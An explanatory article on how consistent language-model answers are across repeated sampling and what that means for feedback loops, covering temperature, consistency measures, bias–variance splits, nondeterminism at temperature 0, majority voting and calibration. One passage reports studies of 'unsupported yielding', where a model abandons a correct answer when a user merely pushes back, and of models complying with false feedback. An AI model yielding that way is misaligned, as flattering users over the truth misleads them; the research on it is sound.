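# Does higher answer consistency across repeated sampling help or hurt language-model performance in feedback loops?

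## The question, and what a feedback loop is

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, can give different answers when asked the same question more than once, though on some questions it gives the same answer every time. Suppose two models each answer about 60 of 100 questions correctly. Model A gives the same 60 right answers and the same 40 wrong ones on every run. Model B's answers vary, so it may miss a question on one run and get it right on the next. Which model gains more if someone tells each one which of its answers are wrong, without giving the right ones?

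Model B looks like the better choice here, because another attempt may well produce a different answer and the person giving feedback objects only to wrong answers. If that person also objected to some of the 60 correct answers, model A's tendency to repeat its answers might be an advantage.

Many AI products now work as agents, meaning that the model takes actions such as editing files or running searches and receives the results. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that proposes an edit, gets a critique from the user and revises the edit. The paper presents this as the dominant way people use agents today.

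### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks one token, adds it to the text so far, and the computation runs again. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy version: a customer-support agent with only four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The conversion uses this formula:

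pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a positive number that sets how strongly the probabilities favour tokens with high scores. The rounded percentages below are the probabilities of the agent's four options at three temperatures, using the same four scores each time.

| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
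|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate the case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for clarification | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring options and a high one spreads it more evenly, but neither changes their ranking. Sampling means drawing a token at random in proportion to these probabilities. At temperature 1, the agent would look up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and deny the request in about 2. At temperature 0, the formula would divide by zero, so software usually takes the top-scoring token every time instead, which is called greedy decoding.

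One different token early on can change the rest of the text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁹⁴ continuations of just 20 tokens. Most of the differences between them don't matter, because people want the final answer, and many texts end in the same one. The probability of the answer "12" is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end in "12". Doing the same for every other answer gives the model's *answer distribution* for that question, which might be 70% on "12", 20% on "14" and the rest spread over other answers.

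Nobody can list all the texts, so researchers estimate the distribution by repeated sampling. They ask the same model the same question several times, each time in a fresh context (the context is all the text the model receives as input), and count how often each answer appears. Model A puts nearly all its probability on a single answer to each question, while Model B spreads its probability over several answers to at least some questions.

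At temperature zero, a model picks the highest-scoring token even when the second-best scores almost the same, so agreement between runs is weak evidence of how the probability was spread. Temperature zero also doesn't guarantee agreement. Computers round off when they add long lists of numbers, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the scores. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, that order can depend on which other requests the server is processing in the same batch, and when two tokens nearly tie, a change in the last digit is enough to swap them. Agents' results also vary for reasons outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal mention databases whose contents change between runs and services that time out.

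Users of some recent models can't lower the temperature to get more repeatable answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none", an option that GPT-6 Astra lacks. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page requires the temperature on Amazon's cloud platform to be 1.0 or left unset, and Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says that a restriction on sampling settings also applies to the successor model.

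### What happens in a feedback loop

A feedback loop is a process in which a model answers, receives some response to the answer, and answers again with that response in view. Step by step:

1. The model receives the question and draws an answer from its answer distribution.
2. A person, a program or a model responds to that answer.
3. The software adds the answer and the response to the context.
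4. The model draws a new answer, this time from its distribution for the longer context.

The loop then goes back to step 2, until an answer passes or the attempts run out.

Yen and colleagues write the first answer as a draw from π(· | x), the model's distribution over answers given the question x. Attempt t is a draw from π(· | x, H), where H is the history of all earlier attempts and the feedback on them. Repeated sampling leaves H out, so each rerun is an independent draw from π(· | x).

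*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an engineer's account of the same thing in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The model either replies to the user or requests a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. Codex runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so it still contains the model's earlier messages word for word, along with the user's replies. Codex replaces the conversation with a condensed version only when it grows too long.

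The loop changes the model's context but not its parameters, the numbers set by training. Changing the context can shift the answer distribution a great deal in either direction. For example, a model that answers "12" in seven of ten fresh runs might almost never give that answer, or might nearly always give it, once the context contains its own earlier "12" and a complaint about it.

Model B would fix some of its 40 mistakes on a plain rerun without feedback, because it samples a new answer. To measure how much the feedback helped, an experimenter has to subtract those fixes. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that answer chemistry questions, uses a fresh resample as its no-feedback baseline. It also compares each feedback message with a neutral request to review the answer, which separates the effect of the message from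 the effect of having a second turn.

When the loop stops also matters. Yen and colleagues stop it at the first right answer, so the model never has to revise one and loses nothing by changing its answer freely. A chat with a user can continue after a right answer. The user can question that answer as easily as a wrong one, and the model may abandon it.

### Kinds of feedback, and which of them can be false

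The simplest kind of feedback is the **verdict**, which indicates only whether the answer was right or wrong. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), it is just the sentence "The answer is wrong!" Being told this reveals the answer to a question with two options, but rules out only one number on a problem with an open-ended numerical answer. A verdict is as reliable as the answer key if the checker has one, but otherwise it can be false. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* tells the model that it is right or wrong regardless of the truth, to test whether the model evaluates the feedback or just complies.

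An **explained correction** says what is wrong with the answer and often how to repair it. In one arm of *Feedback Friction*, a stronger model writes the explanation; it can see the correct answer but must not reveal it. Programs can also write corrections for some tasks. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asks models for a text of an exact length, and a program reports the current word count, the target, how many words to add or cut, and any missing required phrases. These corrections are true and complete by construction. A correction from a person or another model may be false or incomplete, and a false one may do more damage than a false verdict because it gives reasons and sometimes a specific wrong answer to adopt. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) calls a correction "a two-edged signal" and tests true and false ones on the same models.

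When an agent's command fails or its code doesn't pass a test, the agent receives **an error message**. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), the failed call and its error message go into the transcript, and the model sees both when it writes its next call. The message is usually correct that the call failed, but it can suggest the wrong cause. A timeout may only mean that a server was busy, and a failed test sometimes means that the test is wrong.

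**A user's challenge** may contain evidence, or it may be no more than "Are you sure?" *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses this difference to define two kinds of answer change. In "unsupported yielding", the model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back without new information. In "rational updating", it corrects a wrong answer after the user supplies relevant evidence. A user's challenge is probably the easiest kind of feedback to get wrong, since users often ask because they don't know the answer.

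Finally, there is **the model's own review**, in which the software asks the same model to check its work and adds the result to the context like any other feedback. This brings in no outside information unless the model can also consult a tool or a source. *SAFE* (2026), a proposal for checking reasoning with a separate verifier, warns that a model may fail to spot its own invalid step on review. A review can also find fault with a correct answer.

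False feedback makes a loop's results hard to interpret. If the revised answer is still wrong, the feedback may have been bad, or the model may have failed to act on good feedback. Jiang and colleagues used programs as checkers to hold the quality of the feedback fixed, so that they could attribute any remaining errors to the model.

### Consistency, persistence and accuracy

People use "consistent" for several things that come apart once a loop is involved. One question is enough to show the differences: what is the capital of Australia? (It is Canberra.)

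*Consistency* is how much the answers from repeated sampling agree, whether or not they are correct. A model that outputs "Sydney" in response to the same question in ten out of ten new conversations is perfectly consistent.

*Persistence* is keeping an earlier answer within the same conversation. A model says "Canberra", the user objects, and the model says "Canberra" again.

*Accuracy* is how often a model's answers are right. If we ask a model for the capital of Australia in ten fresh conversations, and it answers "Canberra" six times and "Sydney" four times, its accuracy on that question is 60%.

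A model can have consistency, accuracy or persistence without having the other two. It could say "Canberra" in every fresh conversation and still switch to "Sydney" as soon as a user questions the answer, which would make it consistent and accurate but not persistent. Another model might name either city when first asked and then defend that answer. Consistency and accuracy are easiest to measure separately on multiple-choice tests, as in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), where every answer is a single letter. A tester can check whether two runs gave the same letter without knowing which letter is correct. With free text, somebody first has to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same.

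### Should a stable answer stay or go?

The case for keeping a stable answer is that a problem often has several routes to its solution, while different mistakes lead to different answers, so an answer that independent runs agree on is probably right. In *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) propose a hypothesis they call "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness". Their survey also covers a well-known related method, which asks a model several times and takes the majority answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) extends the idea to agents and treats disagreement between an agent's runs as a sign of uncertainty. On this view, a stable answer reflects something the model learned in training, and a passing "Are you sure?" is a poor reason to drop it. An answer that changes from run to run was closer to a guess, so less is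 lost if the model drops it.

The opposite expectation is that consistency hurts once a checker has found the answer wrong. The verdict rules out only that answer. Model B gave meaningful probability to others, possibly including the right one, and can move to them. Model A put almost all its probability on the rejected answer, so it either repeats itself or falls back on options it hardly ever chose before. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes a wrong answer that survives harmless rewordings of the question as a stable preference, in contrast to noise, which would average out under resampling. If that is right, asking again is almost useless. The worry is most serious for bare verdicts, because an explained correction adds information that can in principle make a previously very unlikely answer likely.

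The two views are partly about different questions. The argument for keeping stable answers applies to the 60 questions that model A gets right, and the argument about having nothing new to try applies to the 40 it gets wrong. But someone using the model without an answer key can't tell which group a question belongs to. Both views also depend on an assumption that needs its own evidence: that a model which repeats an answer across fresh contexts will keep it just as consistently when the context contains that answer and an objection to it.

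## How to measure consistency across repeated runs

Suppose a model answers a four-option question ten times, each time in a fresh context, and gives B eight times, A once and C once. On another question it gives B four times, C three times, D twice and A once. The right answer to both questions is A, so the model is right in one run out of ten on each, but its answers are much more concentrated on the first question. The table gives six common measures for the two lists of answers.

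| Measure | Concentrated (B 8, A 1, C 1) | Scattered (B 4, C 3, D 2, A 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement score | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Distinct answers | 3 | 4 |
| Entropy | 0.92 bits | 1.85 bits |
| Collision probability | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| pass@3 | 27% | 27% |
| pass^3 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

### What each measure captures

The **agreement score** is the share of runs that give the most common answer:

s = maxₐ nₐ / n

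Here nₐ is the number of runs that give answer a, and n is the total number of runs. Aman Mehta's *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* accepts the most common answer only when the score reaches a chosen threshold. The score depends only on how many runs give the most common answer, so if eight of ten runs agree, it is 0.8 whether or not the other two agree with each other.

**The number of distinct answers** is the easiest measure to compute, and it is useful when the answers are long sequences of actions. It ignores how often each answer appears, so a 9–1 split and a 5–5 split over ten runs both count as two answers. It also tends to grow with the number of runs, because rare answers have more chances to appear, so a count from ten runs isn't comparable with a count from a hundred.

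**Entropy** takes the whole distribution into account:

H = −Σₐ pₐ log₂ pₐ

Here pₐ is the share of runs giving answer a. Entropy is 0 bits if every run gives the same answer and 2 bits if four answers are equally common. Small samples tend to miss rare answers and so make entropy look lower than it is.

**Collision probability** is the chance that two independent draws match, Σₐ pₐ². Putting the shares from a small sample into this formula gives too high a figure, because it counts each run as matching itself. Counting only pairs of different runs avoids this:

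Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

For the concentrated list, this lowers the estimate from 0.66 to 0.62, and for the scattered one from 0.30 to 0.22.

The last two measures, **pass@k** and **pass^k**, require a way to check whether an attempt succeeded. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance that all k succeed is pass^k = pᵏ. Pass@k suits someone who can recognise a good attempt among several bad ones, for instance by running tests, while pass^k suits a service that has to work every time. Neither depends on how the wrong answers are spread, so their values are the same in both columns of the table.

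An evaluator should compute these probabilities for each task and then average them across tasks. Model A from the opening section, which always gets the same 60 questions out of 100 right, scores 60% on both measures for any k. A model with a 60% chance on every question has the same accuracy, but its pass@3 is 94% and its pass^3 is 22%. Real models fall in between. Mehta cites results for GPT-4o on τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools and interact with users, where the pass rate fell from 60% for one run to 25% when all eight runs had to succeed. With a 60% chance on every task, GPT-4o would have succeeded eight times in a row less than 2% of the time, so it must have solved some tasks almost always and others rarely.

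### When do two answers count as the same?

All of these measures except pass@k and pass^k depend on deciding which answers match. That is easy when the answer is a letter. But if a model answers "Canberra" in six runs and "It is Canberra." in four, exact string matching gives an agreement score of 0.6, whereas a reader would give 1.0.

Checking answers against a key raises the same problem, and the effect can be large. Mehta tested agents on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.6% when its answer had to match the key exactly, and 81.5% under a looser rule that ignores capitalization and accepts an answer if it contains the key or the key contains it.

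The looser rule still rejected "Pasek and Paul" where the key had "Pasek & Paul", and "Kelly Osbourne" where it had "Kelly Lee Osbourne". On the hardest questions, the rule marked 52 consistent results as wrong, and an annotator judged about 30% of them to be right answers in a different form. Loose matching can also accept wrong answers. If the key is "Canberra", this rule would mark "Sydney, not Canberra" correct because it contains "Canberra". The rule also doesn't sort answers into clean groups, because "Paul" matches both "Pasek and Paul" and "Paul Simon", which don't match each other.

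A better approach is to group answers by meaning first and then compute the measure over the groups. Semantic entropy is entropy computed this way. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Canberra" and "It is Canberra." count as one answer. A language model usually makes that judgement, and answers look less consistent if it wrongly splits a group and more consistent if it wrongly merges two.

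In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure the spread of answers to open-ended questions without grouping the answers. They use an embedding model to convert each answer to a list of numbers, then calculate the average squared distance of these lists from their mean. This measure is graded, but two answers that differ only by a "not" could end up close together.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

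Unlike the measures described so far, the bias–variance decomposition from statistics separates a consistent tendency towards a wrong answer from mistakes that change from run to run. Its squared-error version, which uses the Brier score, is the easiest to calculate by hand.

Each answer is represented as a list with one place per option, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 elsewhere. If the right answer is A out of four options, its list is y = (1, 0, 0, 0), and a run that gives B has the list f = (0, 1, 0, 0). The error of a run is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. It is 0 for a right answer and 2 for any wrong one, because a wrong answer's list differs from y by 1 in two places.

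Now let p be the average of f over the runs, which is just the list of answer shares. For any single run,

y − f = (y − p) + (p − f)

Square both sides and average over the runs. The cross term, 2(y − p)·(p − f), disappears because p − f averages to zero. What remains is

E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − p‖² + E‖p − f‖²

where E means the average over runs and ‖·‖² means the sum of squares. The left side is the error. The first term on the right is bias², the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. The second is variance, the spread of individual runs around that average. Expanding the square shows that the variance equals 1 − Σₐ pₐ², or one minus the collision probability.

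For the concentrated list, p = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0):

- bias² = 0.9² + 0.8² + 0.1² = 1.46
- variance = 1 − 0.66 = 0.34

For the scattered list, p = (0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2):

- bias² = 0.9² + 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 1.10
- variance = 1 − 0.30 = 0.70

The total error, averaged over runs, is 1.80 for both lists, because the model is wrong in 90% of runs and each wrong run adds an error of 2. Accuracy determines this total, but consistency affects how much of it is variance. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error, which is 0.34 / 1.80 = 0.19 for the concentrated list and 0.70 / 1.80 = 0.39 for the scattered one.

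Hägele and colleagues calculate error-incoherence for a set of questions by dividing the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. Model A has an error-incoherence of 0 because all its error comes from 40 questions to which it always gives the same wrong answer. Suppose another model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time on each of the 100 questions. Its total error is also 80, but 48 of that is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.6.

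Error-incoherence describes only a model's errors, so it should be read alongside the total error. It is easy to misread as a measure of inconsistency in general. A model that gives the right answer in nine runs and a wrong one in the tenth has an agreement score of 0.9 and an error-incoherence of 0.9. It is rarely wrong, and when it is, the mistake departs from its usual answer.

Hägele and colleagues mainly report a version that replaces squared distance with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They found the same general patterns with the Brier version. For coding tasks, they list each unit test's result as 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail and compare the runs with a list of all 1s.

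Scoring answers only as right or wrong doesn't work as well for a set of questions, because average bias and average variance no longer add up to the average error. Variance raises the error on questions where the model's usual answer is right, since departing from that answer adds errors, but lowers it on questions where the usual answer is wrong, since some departures land on the right answer.

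### How many runs are enough?

Ten identical answers are weaker evidence of consistency than they look. Suppose a model gives its usual answer with probability 1 − q and something else with probability q. The chance that n runs all produce the usual answer is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the largest minority probability that unanimous runs leave open, at a one-sided 95% confidence level:

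q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 10 independent runs give the same answer, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of other answers is 26%. For 21 unanimous runs it is 13%, and getting it below 5% takes 59. So an error that appears in all ten runs may still come from a model that gives some other answer a quarter of the time.

When the runs disagree, a different bound applies. Mehta uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is no more than

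√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With 10 runs, the margin of error at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) is ±0.43, so an observed agreement score of 0.8 would be compatible with a true value below 0.4.

| Runs | Minority probability still possible if all agree | Hoeffding margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | ±0.78 |
| 10 | 26% | ±0.43 |
| 21 | 13% | ±0.30 |
| 30 | 10% | ±0.25 |
| 100 | 3% | ±0.14 |

The proof behind the ±0.43 has a gap because it applies the inequality to one answer, a\*, fixed in advance as the model's true most common answer. The agreement score instead uses whichever answer was most common in the sample, which pushes the score upwards. If a model picks among four options at random, its true score is 0.25, but ten answers always put at least three on one option, so the observed score can't be lower than 0.3. The proof therefore doesn't support the conclusion a user most wants, that a high observed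 score implies a high true one. Requiring the bound to hold for all four options at once fixes this but widens the margin to about ±0.50. Another fix is to choose the answer from one batch of runs and estimate its share from a second. The problem hardly affects the calculation for unanimous runs, because ten runs would almost never agree on an unlikely answer.

These limits apply to a single question. An average over hundreds of questions is much steadier, so studies with ten runs per question can still compare models. Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question for most of their tests and found that this was enough for stable estimates.

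### Ten repetitions on multiple-choice tests

In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, presented at the AAAI conference, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test, and MedQA, a medical test. They asked each question ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, and counted it as consistently answered if at least nine of the ten runs gave the same letter.

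Small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, typically answered between 50% and 85% of questions consistently and usually did best at the lowest temperature. Three medium-sized models, with roughly 50 to 80 billion parameters, reached 96% to 99% on the general-knowledge test at their best temperatures. Memorization may explain some of this higher consistency, since larger models train on more data and are more likely to have seen the test questions.

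Temperature strongly affected the small models' consistency. Llama-3-8B answered 53% of the general-knowledge questions consistently at temperature 0.3, 25% at 0.7 and 11% at 1.0. Yet at 0.3 its overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points across the ten repetitions. A benchmark score can barely change while the answers to many questions do, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

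Pinhanez and colleagues treat nine matches out of ten as equivalent to a 99% chance of giving the same answer, which seems too generous. A model that gives its usual answer 80% of the time would pass this test on 38% of such questions. At the 95% confidence level, a single pass is compatible with a probability as low as 61%. The rule is useful for sorting questions, but the model may still give a different answer to a passing question a sizeable minority of the time.

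### When agents take different routes to the same answer

An agent produces a sequence of actions as well as a final answer, and one can vary without the other. In Mehta's runs, four models produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences per question over ten attempts. Llama 3.1 70B gave less consistent answers on yes/no comparison questions than on questions that required it to link several facts (62.4% against 76.6% agreement), but the number of steps it took varied less on the comparison questions.

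*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured the actions in more detail. Six models attempted 19 office-style tasks ten times each, producing 1,140 traces, or records of everything an agent did. In one task, the agent had to find Alice's email address and send her a message. The tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

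The two main measures are tool sequence similarity and argument consistency. *Tool sequence similarity* compares the order of tools in each pair of runs. It is calculated by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. If one run searches, retrieves and finishes, while another searches twice, retrieves and finishes, the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. *Argument consistency* compares the details that the agent passes to each tool. It is the number of details two runs share divided by the number of distinct details across both runs. Two emails to the same address with different subject lines share one detail out of three, so they score 0.33.

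The average was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. Final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the agents had used the same tools in the same order. Measuring only the final text would have made these agents look almost completely inconsistent.

Differences in tool arguments often didn't matter, since a search for "Alice" and one for "alice" can return the same contact. Yagubyan found no significant link between argument consistency and success. Tool sequences were more informative. Runs succeeded 90.2% of the time where sequence similarity was at least 0.90, and 61.2% of the time where it was lower. That comparison pools easy and hard tasks, so difficulty may explain part of the gap. The estimates for individual tasks are also noisy. When Yagubyan split the runs into halves, the two halves' similarity scores had a correlation of only 0.66, and Yagubyan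 recommends at least 30 runs in future work.

Consistency can also mean that an agent works in a similar way on *different* tasks. Banerjee and Raichura propose a measure of this in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (August 2026). They describe each coding attempt with 12 features, such as its length, how often it produced errors and how much of it was spent editing files. They then train a separate program to predict success from those features and record how much each feature contributed to each prediction. The consistency score is the average similarity of these contribution profiles across an agent's attempts.

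In a comparison of 9,191 attempts by six agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.83 for consistency across tasks and 0.81 for consistency across repeated attempts at the same task. An agent based on Llama 405B scored 0.07 and 0.35, so it was somewhat consistent on the same task but followed no common pattern across tasks.

The size of that gap depends heavily on the method. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the standardised features directly instead of the contribution profiles, all six agents fell between 0.28 and 0.54, and the gap between the Claude and GPT agents and the Llama agents disappeared. The Llama agents also all ran in the same software framework, which may explain some of the difference. Consistency on the same task is more relevant to feedback loops, because a loop returns to one problem repeatedly.

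### Reruns, rewordings and reordered options

Repeated sampling keeps the question the same, so a model can give the same answer on every run and still change it when someone rephrases the question or reorders the options. For example, a model that always picks option A has perfectly consistent reruns, but its choice depends entirely on which option is listed first.

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, measured consistency in 41 models on 12 benchmarks. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options (ABCD, DABC and so on) and took the model's most probable letter, so there was no random sampling. Their *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes between rotations. They compared choices by the option's content, not its letter, so a model that always picks A flips on every question.

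A second number, the *positional skew*, measures how unevenly the changing answers fall on the letters. Multiplying the two numbers gives the standard deviation of how often the model picks each letter, a common measure of overall letter bias. Two models can have the same overall bias even if one changes its answers often with a slight preference for A and the other changes them rarely with a strong one.

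More accurate models flipped much less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy. This is partly because a model that is nearly always right has few questions on which it can flip, but Ok and colleagues found the same relationship where this limit had no effect. They also tested a popular way of reducing flips, which combines the model's probabilities for one order with those for the reverse order. It reduced flips partly by making the model choose the same wrong option every time.

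Some studies mix the two kinds of variation. For their multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues sampled each question 30 times, using ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and running each set three times. Their variance therefore includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as randomness between reruns. That makes sense if the aim is to describe everything that could change a model's answer, but it doesn't directly estimate how much answers vary when the same prompt is repeated.

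### Why outputs vary even at temperature 0

The opening section traced this variation to rounding, which can depend on the other requests in a batch. According to Hydari and Iqbal, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that the variation often comes from changes in the batch, and that the individual calculations can be perfectly repeatable for a batch of a given size. This challenges the popular explanation that outputs vary because processors finish their parallel calculations in an unpredictable order.

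*The Unseen Variable*, a summary of the lab's work, reports that a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different texts when it completed the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0. After the lab replaced the calculations with versions that don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this kind of deterministic mode slows SGLang, a program for running models on servers, by an average of 34%.

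Caching, like batching, can make repeated runs differ. Servers often store calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when the next prompt begins the same way, as every prompt in an agent's loop does. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this caching on 80 tool-use tasks at temperature 0, with only one request on the server at a time. Without caching, repeated runs matched in every token. With caching, the Qwen2.5-7B model took a different path from the uncached run in 37% of tasks at 16-bit precision and in 83% when the model's parameters were compressed to four bits. On a separate set of maths problems, caching changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

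*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that small numerical differences had a negligible effect for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant effect for those between 0.2 and 0.8. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, models that write out long reasoning before they answer are especially sensitive to these differences, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the reasoning.

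When repeated runs disagree at temperature 0, the model may have been close to a tie, but how often they disagree depends on the server's traffic, hardware and cache.

### What to report

A consistency figure should be reported with the number of questions and the number of runs per question. Using only one run per question can give a misleading ranking of models. When Mehta repeatedly drew one run per question from the recorded data, 29% of the draws ranked the four models differently from the full set of runs.

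The report also needs the temperature and any other sampling settings, along with evidence that they took effect. Gemini 3 Pro initially produced identical action sequences in more than 99% of Mehta's runs at temperature 0.7. The service did not fully apply the temperature unless the request also set top_p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens. With top_p set, the model averaged 3.2 different sequences per question. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that the service ignores temperature settings for that model, so a tester could request temperature 0 and get ordinary sampling. In such cases, the report should say that the tester could not control the temperature. For agents, it should also say whether the tools' outputs could change between runs.

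Researchers should also report whether they counted answers as matching based on exact text, a letter, the same meaning, the same tools or the same test results. They should specify who or what judged the matches, and whether the prompts were identical or included rewordings.

Finally, accuracy should appear next to consistency, preferably broken down by question. Pinhanez and colleagues report both the share of consistent answers that are right and the share of questions with consistent answers. For Llama 3.3 70B at temperature 0.3 on the general-knowledge test, these are 0.81 and 98%. The model gave the same wrong answer at least nine times out of ten on 18% of all the questions, so the 98% alone would make it look more reliable than it is.

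## How far agreement signals a correct answer

Majority voting asks a model the same question many times and keeps the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* for problems that a model solves by writing out its reasoning first. The method relies on the idea from the opening section that right answers repeat across runs while wrong ones vary.

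"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" compares a single greedy solution with a majority vote over 40 sampled solutions per question. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, solved 56.5% of the school maths problems in GSM8K with a single solution and 74.4% with a vote. A much weaker model, UL2, went from 4.1% to 7.3%. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of words, UL2 scored 0% both ways, because a vote can't pick an answer that hardly ever appears. On a coin-flip puzzle with two possible answers, it scored 50.4% without voting and 50.5% with it, because voting amplifies whatever lead the right answer already has, and here it had none.

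Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to solutions that PaLM assigned a higher probability. This made no difference to accuracy on the school maths problems (74.1%), because the solutions' length-adjusted probabilities were about equal. Counting how many runs reached the same answer provided information that the probability of a single solution didn't.

### When the most common answer is wrong

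The right answer wins a vote among repeated runs if it gets more votes than any other answer, which can be far less than half. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right in 30% of runs. If the other 70% is spread evenly across ten wrong answers, a vote among 40 runs picks the right answer more than 95% of the time.

Now suppose that 30% of the runs give the right answer, 40% agree on one wrong answer, and the remaining 30% are scattered among other wrong answers. The right answer wins only about 22% of 40-run votes and about 1% of 400-run votes, so more sampling makes the result worse. Voting raised PaLM's average score because it gained more on questions where the right answer was the most common than it lost on questions where a wrong answer was.

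In their "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness" hypothesis, Liang and colleagues give a reason to expect greater consistency to improve accuracy. Most of the text that models learn from is accurate, but cleaning can't remove a small share of errors. A model learns a blurred version of that text, so its answers vary. Making the model more consistent removes some of the blur, which strengthens both right and wrong answers. Because there are more right answers, overall accuracy should rise.

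Liang and colleagues don't expect the hypothesis to hold for questions outside the training text, such as unfamiliar puzzles or questions that need outside information. The hypothesis is also about averages, so it can fail on individual questions. Training text that is mostly accurate may still repeat a popular misconception more often than the truth, and a more consistent model would do worse on that question.

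Their hypothesis concerns the effect of making a model more consistent. Whether a model's consistent answers are right more often than its inconsistent ones is a separate question that is easier to test. Xiao et al. (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, looked for this link in eight datasets covering question answering, summarization and writing database queries, and found that it was common.

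### Turning agreement into a confidence score

Agreement is a *calibrated* measure of confidence if, for example, answers that 80% of runs agree on are right 80% of the time. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024) tested how close agreement comes to this in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*. They drew 40 answers per question at temperature 0.4, using eight models and nine sets of reasoning problems, and took the most common answer each time.

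One study turned the spread of answers into a confidence score in three ways: the agreement score (the share of runs that give the most common answer), a rescaled entropy, and the gap between the shares of the two most common answers. The gap is useful when a model's answers are split mainly between two options. If 45% of runs give one answer and 40% give another, the agreement score is 0.45 but the gap is only 0.05.

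Each method's score is the squared difference between its confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over the questions. Lower scores are better, and a constant confidence of 50% scores 0.25. For GPT-4, the three consistency measures scored between 0.114 and 0.119, while the better of two methods that asked the model for its confidence scored 0.154. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the consistency measures scored between 0.205 and 0.221, while asking the model scored 0.271, worse than the constant 50%.

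Larger LLaMA models had better-calibrated agreement scores (0.232 at 7 billion parameters and 0.154 at 70 billion, where lower is better). Some of this improvement probably comes from higher accuracy, since a model that is nearly always right and nearly always consistent scores well even if consistency is only weakly linked to correctness. A version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions did worse than the original (0.216 versus 0.183).

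Three to five samples were enough for a clear improvement, and the gains levelled off at about 15 to 20. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that more samples generally helped, although one model's scores got slightly worse on two tests between 5 and 20 samples. Extra samples make the estimate of agreement more precise, but they can't help with questions where the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

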